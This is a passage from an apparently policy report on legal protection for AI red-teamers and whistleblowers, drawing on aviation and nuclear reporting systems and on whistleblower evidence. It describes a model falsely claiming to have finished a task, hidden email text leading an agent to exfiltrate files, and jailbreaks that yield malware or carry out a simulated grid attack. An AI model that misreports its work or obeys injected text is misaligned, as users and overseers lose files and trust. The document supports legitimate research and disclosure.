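Most of these protections grew out of computer security, where people broadly agree on what a flaw is. If a bug lets one customer read another's chats, the developer wants to know and can usually fix it. It is harder to say what counts as a flaw in a model's behaviour. The table gives the likely position under the Justice Department's policy and the older company safe harbours, all written for security research.

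| Finding | Is it a security flaw? | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| One customer can read another's chats | Yes | Covered |
| Hidden text in an email makes an AI agent send out private files | Yes | Probably covered |
| A jailbreak makes the model write malware | Arguable | Depends on the company's policy |
| The model ranks job applicants differently by race | No | Probably not covered |
| The model falsely claims to have finished a task | Usually not | Probably not covered |
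| The model can attack a power grid | The ability is not, but the failed safeguard may be | Doubtful |

The gap matters less for lawsuits than the table suggests. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias by sending it 1,000 invented CVs has not broken into anything, and would have a strong defence under the CFAA after *Van Buren*. The greater risk is that the developer will suspend their account, because its systems may treat 1,000 near-identical requests as abuse. A researcher who studies bias therefore benefits more from the technical safe harbour, while someone who tests an AI agent's access to private files also needs the legal one.

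### Standard reports of AI flaws

A safe harbour that requires prompt reports is of limited use if the developer has no way to receive them. Security researchers have had common reporting forms and deadlines for decades. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed something similar for AI.

Their standard report would identify the model version, describe the flaw and the conditions in which it appears, and explain how to reproduce it. The researcher would also state which policy the behaviour violates, how serious and common the problem seems, and whom it affects. Frequency matters because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts and one that fails every time would look the same in a single screenshot.

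Under the proposal, developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, including those that are not security problems, and would protect the people who sent them. A shared centre would pass reports on to everyone affected, because a single jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In 2023, for example, researchers developed strings of odd text on open models and found that they also worked on commercial chatbots. If the researchers had told only one developer, the others would have stayed exposed.

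A shared centre would have the same weakness as a regulator's archive, because its collection of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. It could reduce the risk by publishing a short description of each flaw and sending the prompts only to the affected developers.

### People who only claim to be researchers

The 2024 proposal bases protection on what people do, so a criminal who uses a jailbreak to write ransomware should not gain protection by claiming afterwards that it was an experiment. The criminal did not report the flaw and intended to harm other people's computers. The Justice Department's policy likewise treats someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort money as acting in bad faith.

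This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court considers the conduct after the event anyway. It is less convincing for suspensions, which are supposed to stop harm early. If a developer hesitates before closing the account of a user who keeps asking how to make a pathogen more infectious, and that user is a terrorist, the delay may give them several more days of access. They would still have any instructions they obtained, even if a court later ruled that they had acted in bad faith.

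The proposal requires a developer to make only "reasonable efforts" to spare researchers, so the developer could suspend a suspicious account at once and review it afterwards. It could also require advance approval for work on weapons and cyberattacks while leaving research on bias open to anyone. But the most dangerous abilities would then get the fewest independent checks, especially if the developer controlled the approvals. That is a good reason to have a university or public body make those decisions.

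Strict enforcement also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues warn that bans may deter honest researchers more than criminals, who will look for the same weaknesses anyway. An academic who publishes under their own name cannot replace a banned account as easily as a criminal with a stolen card.

### An outsider finds the omitted result

Suppose that after the model in the invented case is released, an academic, C, pays for an ordinary account. C builds a simulated power grid on a university computer, with the university's permission, and uses a jailbreak to get past the model's safeguards. The model carries out the whole attack, as it did for A and B.

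C has broken the usage policy but probably not the CFAA, because the account was valid and the university agreed to the attack on its own computer. The jailbreak is probably not circumvention under Section 1201 either, according to the Copyright Office's analysis. The developer is more likely to suspend C's account than to sue, and it might suspend the account after three runs, before C can tell how often the safeguards fail. If C opens a second account, Section 1201 probably still does not apply, but the CFAA might, especially if the developer has told C in writing to stay away.

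C then sends the developer a flaw report and proposes to publish in 90 days. C can send the same report to California's attorney general immediately. C has not signed an NDA, and trade-secret law generally allows people to discover a secret independently, so C could also talk to a journalist at much less risk than A or B. The terms of service might still give the developer grounds to sue, so C would want a safe harbour before publishing.

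C does not know about the earlier tests, so C cannot accuse the developer of hiding them and can say only that the claim of effective safeguards looks wrong. But if the developer repeated that claim after receiving C's report, it would be hard to defend as an honest mistake. An official who reads C's report would also have a reason to ask for the developer's own cyber tests, including A's and B's.

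If the developer had made both commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed, it could not sue C for this work and would have to reinstate the account. C would have to avoid real power grids and keep the jailbreak secret for the agreed period. The duty of secrecy covers the details of a vulnerability, so C could arguably announce on the first day that the safeguards had failed and wait 90 days to explain how.

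## Confidential reporting in aviation, and protection of safety concerns in nuclear power

A safe harbour for researchers like C offers protection in exchange for a prompt report. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots who break a rule by mistake and report it to NASA usually escape a penalty, and NASA removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the report. The nuclear industry relies more on pressure from its regulator, which can fine a plant's owner for punishing a worker and can refuse to let a closed plant restart. Both systems also try to get the hazard fixed, whereas a successful retaliation claim gets the worker money or a job back but may leave the hazard in place.

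### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

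The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as saying it "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the programme. A pilot who has just broken a rule has a reason not to tell the agency that can suspend their licence. NASA has no power over that licence and does not employ airline staff. It is independent of the FAA's enforcement staff, but it relies on FAA funding to run the system.

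### How a report becomes an alert

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from anyone, though most come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. They can report their own mistake, someone else's, or a hazard such as a confusing sign. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) set out the steps:

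1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days.
3. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The names stay on these reports.
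4. With any other report, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then deletes whatever could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the reporter and keeps no copy.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
6. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. It sends urgent alerts as bulletins and the rest as notices, and raises some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. Recipients often act anyway. For example, after a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

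NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026, 69% of them from pilots. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports are useful mainly in bulk, because they show which mistakes crews keep making. They helped the FAA write its 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical moments of a flight.

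### The waiver of penalties

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish someone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA might learn of the same incident from a controller or a radar record. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

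- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who misreads an altitude would qualify for the waiver, but one who takes off knowing that the aircraft is overdue for an inspection would not. The waiver is FAA policy rather than statute, though a federal regulation separately limits how the FAA can use the reports. Air traffic controllers have their own programme with different terms.

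The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it. That record probably matters as much as the waiver, because a pilot has to trust NASA before sending a report.

### The warnings about LaGuardia

On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada jet hit a fire truck on a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both pilots died. A controller had cleared the truck to cross. *'Please do something'* (Ellis and Hicken, 2026) found that the confidential reporting system had received at least a dozen reports about LaGuardia in the two years before the crash. Its title quotes a pilot who wrote in the summer of 2025 that controllers there were "pushing the line". CBS News' *Pilots at LaGuardia have complained about close calls* (2026) counted at least 122 reports of ground conflicts at the airport since 2000. In a 2001 report, a pilot taking off from the same runway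 estimated that the aircraft had cleared a snowplough by 50 to 75 feet.

It is hard to tell whether acting on these reports would have prevented the collision. Crews report near misses at many busy airports, so LaGuardia may stand out only in hindsight. Regulators had not necessarily verified the individual reports, which is harder to do after NASA removes the names because investigators can no longer contact the reporters.

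Journalists could at least find the warnings, because NASA publishes them. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that shields a different set of safety information, which companies and other groups volunteer through a partnership called the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. The order does not affect NASA's system. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, the FAA can withhold the volunteered information from public-records requests indefinitely, with exceptions for cases such as possible crimes and reckless conduct. The FAA argued that companies might not share it otherwise.

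### Two laws for aviation workers

The FAA's waiver does not bind an airline, which could still dismiss a pilot for reporting. Since 2000, a separate US statute, section 42121 of Title 49, has forbidden airlines and their contractors to punish workers for telling their employer or the federal government about a suspected violation of FAA rules or other federal aviation safety law. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended the statute to aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers.

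The aviation whistleblower statute has the 90-day deadline and the contributing-factor test that S. 1792 would adopt for AI workers. But aviation workers cannot move a slow case to a federal trial court, and the statute does not clearly protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers to report events that may pose a significant risk, and gives them 72 hours to do so. An organisation that receives such a report has another 72 hours to notify its national authority. A separate EU regulation lists the events, so an engineer who finds a cracked part can look up whether to report it.

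In return, EU governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learn about only from a report, although their criminal law can override this. Employers may not punish staff for what a report reveals. Both protections exclude wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk. The ban on punishment also covers contracted staff, and it binds both their employer and the organisation they provide services to. Under a similar rule for AI, B would have to report the failed test within three days, and the developer could not demand B's removal from the project for doing so.

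### Section 211 and refusals to take part

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Employee protection*, protects workers in the American nuclear industry. It covers employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy, companies that hold or seek an NRC licence, and those companies' contractors and subcontractors.

An employer may not punish a worker for reporting an alleged violation of nuclear safety law to the employer, or for testifying to Congress or in official proceedings. Workers may also refuse to take part in a practice that is illegal if they have told the employer why they think it is. If A's manager asked A to approve the paragraph that calls the model's safeguards effective, a rule like this would let A decline to sign after saying that the paragraph would break SB 53. California's Section 1102.5 already protects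 such refusals if the activity would in fact break the law.

Section 211 mentions violations rather than dangers in general, but few real hazards in a plant fall outside NRC rules, which require plant owners to find and correct any condition that could undermine safety. Legislators could get much the same result in AI by requiring developers to correct the faults they find. SB 53 instead lets developers decide most of what they promise.

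A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which is supposed to finish its investigation in 30 days and issue an order in 90. If the department has made no final decision after a year, the worker can sue in federal court. Both sides face the same tests of proof as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Section 211 also separates the employment dispute from the safety question. The Labor Department must tell the NRC about each complaint, and the NRC may not delay action on a substantial hazard while the department investigates. If the worker loses, the NRC must ignore that result when deciding whether the hazard exists. AI law has no equivalent. If A sued under SB 53 and lost because A had copied files, the developer could tell regulators that a court had rejected A's case, even though the model's safeguards would not have improved.

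### How the NRC handles concerns

Anyone can report a concern to the NRC by telephone, by letter or by speaking to one of the inspectors it stations at each plant. The NRC calls the concern an allegation until it has checked the facts. A review board decides whether to inspect the plant, open an investigation or ask the owner for an explanation, and the NRC tells the person the result in writing. The NRC limits who learns the person's name but does not promise complete secrecy.

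The regulation that bans gag clauses, 10 CFR 50.7, also forbids retaliation, so the NRC can itself fine a plant owner that retaliates, issue an order against it or revoke its licence. A worker who was fired still has to go through the Labor Department to get the job back.

When the NRC finds that staff are afraid to speak up, it can send the owner a public letter, usually called a chilling effect letter, to ask how the company will respond. It does not have to prove retaliation first. In March 2016 it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority about the Watts Bar plant, where operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The NRC imposes no penalty through the letter, but it warns the owner and informs the public before anyone has won a case.

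### Retaliation at Millstone

The Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. In May 1993 the NRC (1993) proposed to fine it $100,000, partly for harassing Paul Blanch, a supervisor who had raised a potentially significant safety issue. The investigation had taken more than two and a half years. A second $100,000 fine followed in July 1994 for harassing an engineer.

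The third case resembles B's situation. A Labor Department judge found that Northeast and its contractor, Bartlett Nuclear, had retaliated against a Bartlett employee who raised safety concerns. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1996) proposed fining Northeast, the client, another $100,000. The agency had doubled the base amount of $50,000, partly to emphasise that workers must be able to speak without fear. No American law would let a regulator fine an AI developer for getting B sacked by the testing firm.

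The fines seem to have changed little. Northeast's own reviews had found since 1991 that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns, and a January 1996 review found many of the same problems.

The reactors closed for technical reasons. Unit 1 stopped for refuelling in November 1995, and inspectors then found possible violations in how the plant handled its fuel. Northeast shut the other two early in 1996 because of problems with safety equipment. In June the NRC moved all three into a category of plants that could not restart without the Commission's authorisation (Callan, 1998, *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*).

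### The 1996 order and the restart

An NRC team had meanwhile reviewed ten years of concerns at Millstone. It found that workers had been taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, a sign that they did not trust the company's own process. On 24 October 1996 the agency issued NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), which set these terms:

- Before any reactor restarted, Northeast had to produce a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and start to carry it out.
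- It had to hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. Nobody in that organisation could have worked on the activities it would oversee.
- The overseer's staff had unrestricted access to the site and could investigate alleged harassment and survey employees.
- The overseer had to report to the NRC and Northeast at the same time, at least every three months, and Northeast had to answer each recommendation.
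- If a worker would not take a concern to either of them, the overseer had to accept it and pass it to the NRC.
- The oversight would continue until Northeast had corrected the problems to the NRC's satisfaction.

Northeast hired Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. In April 1998 Little Harbor judged Northeast's progress good enough for a restart. NRC staff checked a sample of the company's work themselves and agreed. On 15 June the Commission authorised Unit 3 to restart, which it did in July, about 27 months after closing. Northeast also had engineering problems to fix, so the order on employee concerns does not account for the whole delay.

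Retaliation continued during the oversight, but this time the company found it. In September 1997 Northeast told the NRC that its own concerns programme and Little Harbor had separately found retaliation against two contract workers, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*. The NRC confirmed this and proposed a fine of $88,000, partly because, it said, Northeast's legal and contracts departments had failed to question the dismissals and the company had not trained its contractors' supervisors in the rules.

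Little Harbor was in some ways an embedded evaluator backed by a regulator. Its contract barred it from working for Northeast for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would not write flattering reports to win more work. Northeast later asked to drop that clause and keep the firm on. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, did not object, because the firm had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. California's lawmakers removed a comparable 12-month rule from AB 1405 before it had applied to anyone.

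The NRC lifted the order in 1999. It then cited Northeast for three more acts of retaliation but imposed no fine because the company had since made extensive corrections. It also cited one Millstone manager and reprimanded four others over the treatment of three employees between 1993 and 1995, according to its later review of those sanctions (NRC, 2000).

The NRC's fines for retaliation were small compared with those it later sought for technical failures. In 1997 it proposed a $2.1 million penalty, its largest until then, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The NRC attributed many of the violations behind that penalty to poor engineering and a failure to correct known problems. The restart condition gave the agency far more power over Northeast than any of the fines did, because a reactor earns no money while it is closed.

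### What AI regulation has and lacks

| Feature | Where it exists | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed list of events to report | EU aviation law | Partial. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident but omits failed tests like A's |
| A trusted receiver that cannot punish anyone | NASA's system | None with legal backing |
| A waiver for honest mistakes | US and EU aviation | None for staff |
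| Regulator's fines for retaliation | US nuclear power | None in the US. In the EU, national law sets penalties |
| A licence that the regulator can withhold | US nuclear power | None. The European Commission can restrict a model that poses a systemic risk |

The main obstacle to copying NASA's system is that far fewer people could be the source of a report. A pilot's report about a missed instruction can be hard to trace among 10,000 others that month. Removing A's name would protect A much less, because so few people know about the test. To make A harder to identify, the receiver could wait until staff at several companies had described similar failures and then publish the pattern, but A's warning is urgent.

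The waiver would not help much with A's report either. A has broken no safety rule and fears the developer, not the government. The developer probably omitted the result on purpose, so a waiver for inadvertent violations would not cover the omission. The aviation model would be more useful to an engineer whose badly configured test let a model reach a real computer network. That engineer has a reason to hide the mistake, and other developers may soon repeat it, just as TWA's crew repeated another airline's mistake.

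Finding a body to receive reports is easier. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models and cannot fine anyone, so its position is similar to NASA's, but it has no waiver to offer. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways with their regulator, so Congress would have a precedent for asking a trusted body to serve a second industry. AI developers and their staff would still have to believe that the body would never pass on a name.

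The nuclear approach depends on licensing, and American AI developers do not need a licence. The EU's system is closer to the nuclear one, but the Commission's power to restrict a model depends on the danger the model poses, and may not cover a developer merely because its staff are afraid to speak up. The NRC could impose its order because it treats that fear as a safety problem in itself.

A legislature could borrow that idea without requiring licences. If SB 53 required each large developer's safety framework to include a working process for handling staff concerns, the attorney general could act against a developer that ignored or punished the people who used it. This power would be much weaker than the power to keep a reactor closed, but it would not depend on A's willingness to sue.

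Licensing also has serious drawbacks. The regulator would need experts who could judge both a model and a workplace, and a slow regulator could delay harmless products. Large companies could bear the expense more easily than small ones. A single false accusation should not stop a release. That did not happen at Millstone, where the NRC acted after five years of similar findings by the company's own reviewers, but this was far too slow for Blanch and the others.

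### Proposals that copy the two designs

The AI Incident Database, which went public in 2020, is modelled on aviation's collections of past failures. It relies on public reports, mostly in the press, so it can help developers learn from known failures but cannot reveal a test result that a company has kept secret. The shared centre for AI flaws that Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed in 2025 would also pass warnings between competing companies, as NASA does in aviation.

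The House subcommittee's Defense Department programme would be closer still, because it pairs incident reports with protected disclosures, but it would cover only the military's AI. The independent organisation in the "Right to Warn" letter could fill NASA's role for the whole AI industry, but the letter asked companies to cooperate with it voluntarily. Companies could not waive a regulator's penalties, and if one withdrew, its staff would have no protection when reporting to the organisation.

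In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed applying licensing, the main tool of nuclear regulation, to AI. An independent body would license companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, on condition that they test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy advanced systems without taking part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. A regulator with either power could hold back a model that failed its tests. To do what the NRC did at Millstone, it would also need authority to hold back a model because the people who tested it were afraid to raise concerns.

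## Evidence on whether these protections work

Regulators repeatedly fined Millstone's owner while its managers kept punishing workers, but one plant is weak evidence about whistleblower law in general. Economists have used much larger samples, nearly all from corporate fraud, to test whether insiders expose wrongdoing, what harm they suffer for it, and whether companies behave better afterwards.

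### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who had exposed each of the frauds they studied at large US companies. Employees exposed the largest share (19%), ahead of industry regulators (16%) and the media (14%). The version published in 2010 covers 216 cases from 1996 to 2004 and puts the employees' share at about 18%.

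People and organizations with an explicit mandate to find fraud exposed 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. That increase fits the argument for giving auditors legal duties. But the Act changed many things at once, and auditors had just seen Enron's accounting firm collapse, so legal duties may not explain the increase.

The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so we cannot use it to estimate how often an employee who knows of a fraud reports it. The true rate is probably low. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consultancy, points out that several employees at each of these companies knew about at least part of the fraud, and in most cases none of them exposed it.

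EY puts the share of all fraud uncovered by whistleblower tips much higher, at 43%. That figure probably includes tips from customers and suppliers as well as staff, and small thefts as well as large frauds. The lower figure fits A's situation better because A would be accusing the company itself.

### What reporting costs the employee

In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, that person alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly. In a 2011 survey of US workers, summarised by CFA Institute, a much smaller share (22%) of those who had reported wrongdoing at work said they had suffered retaliation.

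Both figures are based on the workers' own accounts, but they describe different situations. Most workplace reports concern problems like a colleague's false expenses, which managers may be glad to hear about. The frauds in the first study threatened the company and its executives. A's report is closer to a report of one of those frauds, since it could force the developer to withdraw a model it has just released.

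Fear also stops people from reporting. In the same survey, 46% of those who saw wrongdoing and did not report it gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

### Effects on enforcement and conduct

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined US government records of employees' allegations with enforcement cases over false accounts. Where a whistleblower was involved, companies and individuals paid larger penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators started proceedings sooner. These differences may arise partly because employees more often report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

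*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compares companies whose employees had filed complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley with similar companies that had faced none. The companies with complaints then showed fewer signs of misreporting and took fewer risks with tax for at least two years. A complaint might therefore do some good even if the employee loses. However, Wilde measured warning signs in the accounts, not proven fraud, and a company in trouble often improves for other reasons, such as a new finance director.

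The threat of a report may also deter fraud before anyone complains. Chicago Booth describes a study by Lee of state laws that let insiders sue over fraud against the state and keep part of the money recovered. Exposure to these laws cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and the SEC's award programme had a similar effect. If the 7% is a relative reduction, there would be 93 frauds for every 100 that would have occurred without the laws.

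Some evidence also supports internal channels. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes records from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. Among the more than 1,000 US public companies covered, those with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so the channels may not have caused the difference. But an AI developer shouldn't take a lack of reports as a sign that it has few problems.

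### What happens to retaliation claims

The Labor Department's latest published outcomes by statute appear to cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. The table totals the six most recent years of figures from OSHA, which handles the first stage of these claims, because the yearly numbers are small.

| Law | Fiscal years | Total | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
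|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (finance) | 2023 | 114 | 2 | 17 | 73 | 12 | 10 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (finance) | 2018–2023 | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 89 (11%) | 83 (10%) |
| Section 42121 (aviation) | 2023 | 66 | 2 | 9 | 43 | 0 | 12 |
| Section 42121 (aviation) | 2018–2023 | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 0 | 60 (12%) |
| Section 211 (nuclear) | 2023 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
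| Section 211 (nuclear) | 2018–2023 | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 6 (4%) | 17 (11%) |

OSHA upheld about one in 90 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. About a fifth of workers who filed complaints in finance and aviation either won or settled, as did 28% in nuclear power. The figures do not include the size of the settlements, so some of these workers may have received very little.

Nuclear workers also file fewer complaints than they used to. The number fell from 64 in 2013 to 13 in 2023, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* and later figures, while the number of operating reactors fell by only about a tenth. The decline could mean that employers retaliate less often or that workers no longer expect a complaint to help.

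### Why a low success rate is hard to interpret

The simplest explanation for a 1% success rate is that most of the claims are weak. Some people who report a problem lose their jobs for other reasons, and investigators are right to dismiss their complaints.

Poor enforcement could produce the same number. The Labor Department's inspector general audited a year of OSHA's whistleblower investigations, up to October 2009, under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws. According to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*, about 80% of the investigations failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements. Investigators found merit in 2% of cases. An investigator who skips an essential step will sometimes miss retaliation, though the audit does not establish how often. The audit is also old, and OSHA may have improved since.

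The official success rate can also understate how many claims were good, because the strongest ones often leave before OSHA decides them. Suppose 25 of 100 workers have good claims. If 20 of them settle, four move to federal court as Trevor Murray did, and OSHA upholds the last one, the official success rate is 1%. A law that works well could even lower the rate by deterring obvious retaliation, which would leave only the doubtful cases.

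But OSHA rejects some complaints at a first screening and does not count them among its investigated cases. National Law Review cites a Bloomberg BNA study in which only 41% of complaints filed from 2011 to 2013 under the workplace safety law passed that screening. If screening under the other laws is similar, the 1% rate covers only complaints that had already passed it, so weak claims explain the low rate less fully.

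A has a dated memo and was dismissed soon after reporting, so A could reasonably hope to settle. I would therefore read the 1% rate as evidence that few workers get a public finding in their favour, which is what would warn other employers, and not as A's chance of success.

Staffing may affect future claims. Under a proposal for the 2027 fiscal year, OSHA would keep workplace safety claims and about two-thirds of its current whistleblower staff. JD Supra reports that another Labor Department office would enforce the remaining whistleblower laws and several civil rights laws with 110 employees. Claims under S. 1792 would probably go to that office, whose staff would need to learn about AI companies on top of their other duties.

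### The SEC's tips and awards

| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awards | People awarded | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | About $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | Over $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Most of these figures come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The annual totals vary widely because a few people receive most of the money. In 2023, one person received $279 million, nearly half the total. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thinks the agency has become less generous, though it still strongly supports the programme.

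The 65 awards in 2026 equal one for every 400 tips, but this is not a success rate either, because awards usually follow tips from years earlier and many tips never lead to a case with sanctions large enough for an award. Of the people who applied for an award in 2025, the SEC turned down 275, more than five times the number it rewarded. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, calculates that the SEC granted about 16% of the award claims it decided that year, down from 35% in 2024.

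A whistleblower can give the SEC useful information and still not be paid. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one who explained complicated transactions to investigators and named key witnesses. The SEC approved an award but paid nothing at the time because it had not collected any money from the wrongdoer. The fall in enforcement actions is a bigger problem for future whistleblowers, because without a case there is no money to share with them.

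### False and opportunistic reports

Employers often object that protection and awards will attract false reports. An employee who expects to be sacked could make a report just to have grounds for a lawsuit, and someone who wants an award could send in guesses.

The best evidence on awards comes from the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets insiders sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare, where the Act applies widely because the government pays many of the bills, with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others. The researchers found no increase in frivolous suits.

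Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came to a similar conclusion in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They built a database of lawsuits under the Act and looked at what happened after appeals court rulings made awards more attractive in some parts of the country. Insiders filed more suits. The Justice Department investigated them for longer and joined a larger share, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak cases, those shares should have fallen. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to save on legal fees, so the department's decision to join is the better sign that a case is strong.

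These results may not apply to every reward program. An insider who sues under the Act usually needs a lawyer, and lawyers paid a share of the winnings turn away hopeless cases. A tip to the SEC is free, and some people abuse that. The SEC attributes about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in 2025 to two people. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024) reports that the same two people sent nearly 7,000 tips in 2023 and more than 14,000 in 2024, well over half of that year's total. Without them, the number of tips was roughly flat from 2022 to 2024.

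Two people can therefore waste much of an agency's time, but the problem is the number of submissions more than dishonesty, and an agency can filter for it. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and barred five in 2025. It also cut eight awards that year because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report. Such cuts give people a reason not to let a fraud grow in the hope of a larger fine.

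Language models could make the problem of tip volume worse, because they let anyone write a long, plausible complaint in minutes. Whistleblower lawyers say AI is leading to a surge of tips, some of which may eventually become "compelling" cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). The SEC's total number of tips did not rise in 2026, so the surge may have come late in the year, or the tips may have gone to lawyers first.

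There is also some evidence that offering money can discourage reporting. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) describes survey experiments in which more than 2,000 employees said how they would react to wrongdoing at an imaginary company under different legal rules. When people already found the conduct morally offensive, offering money was unnecessary and sometimes made them less willing to report. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do when their job is at risk. Still, many AI safety researchers took their jobs because they worry about catastrophe, so a small award might insult them and cover little of their lost equity.

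This evidence does not show how often workers report a danger in order to protect themselves from dismissal, because the award studies did not test that. SB 53's reasonable-cause test and the employer's defence both limit workers' ability to do this.

### What AI staff know about their channels

AIWI and Coventry University are surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks about staff's concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they could use. The university's ethics board approved the questions, and respondents can skip any of them, including the one about their employer.

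AIWI cannot check respondents' identities directly without losing anonymity, so it uses controlled recruitment routes, looks for inconsistent answers and includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises not to collect metadata but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean something harmless by this, but the contradiction could put off the cautious employees whose views matter most.

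No results appear to have been published, unless this is the survey that Ganz and Koch cite. Any result will need careful reading, because people who distrust their employer are more likely to answer, and AIWI campaigns for stronger protection. Researchers would need a random sample from a staff list to estimate how common distrust is, and only the companies have such a list.

Some insiders interviewed by campaigners said they did not know their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. One expected that reporting a concern officially would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal, and these would be harder to prove in court. There were too few interviews to establish how common these views are.

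HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a larger survey, of 2,400 executives and employees at companies in general. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, while 90% of executives thought staff were comfortable doing so. Most respondents presumably use AI systems rather than build them, but the same gap may well exist at AI developers. It is a reason not to rely on a company's own description of its culture.

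### Reports and lawsuits since January 2026

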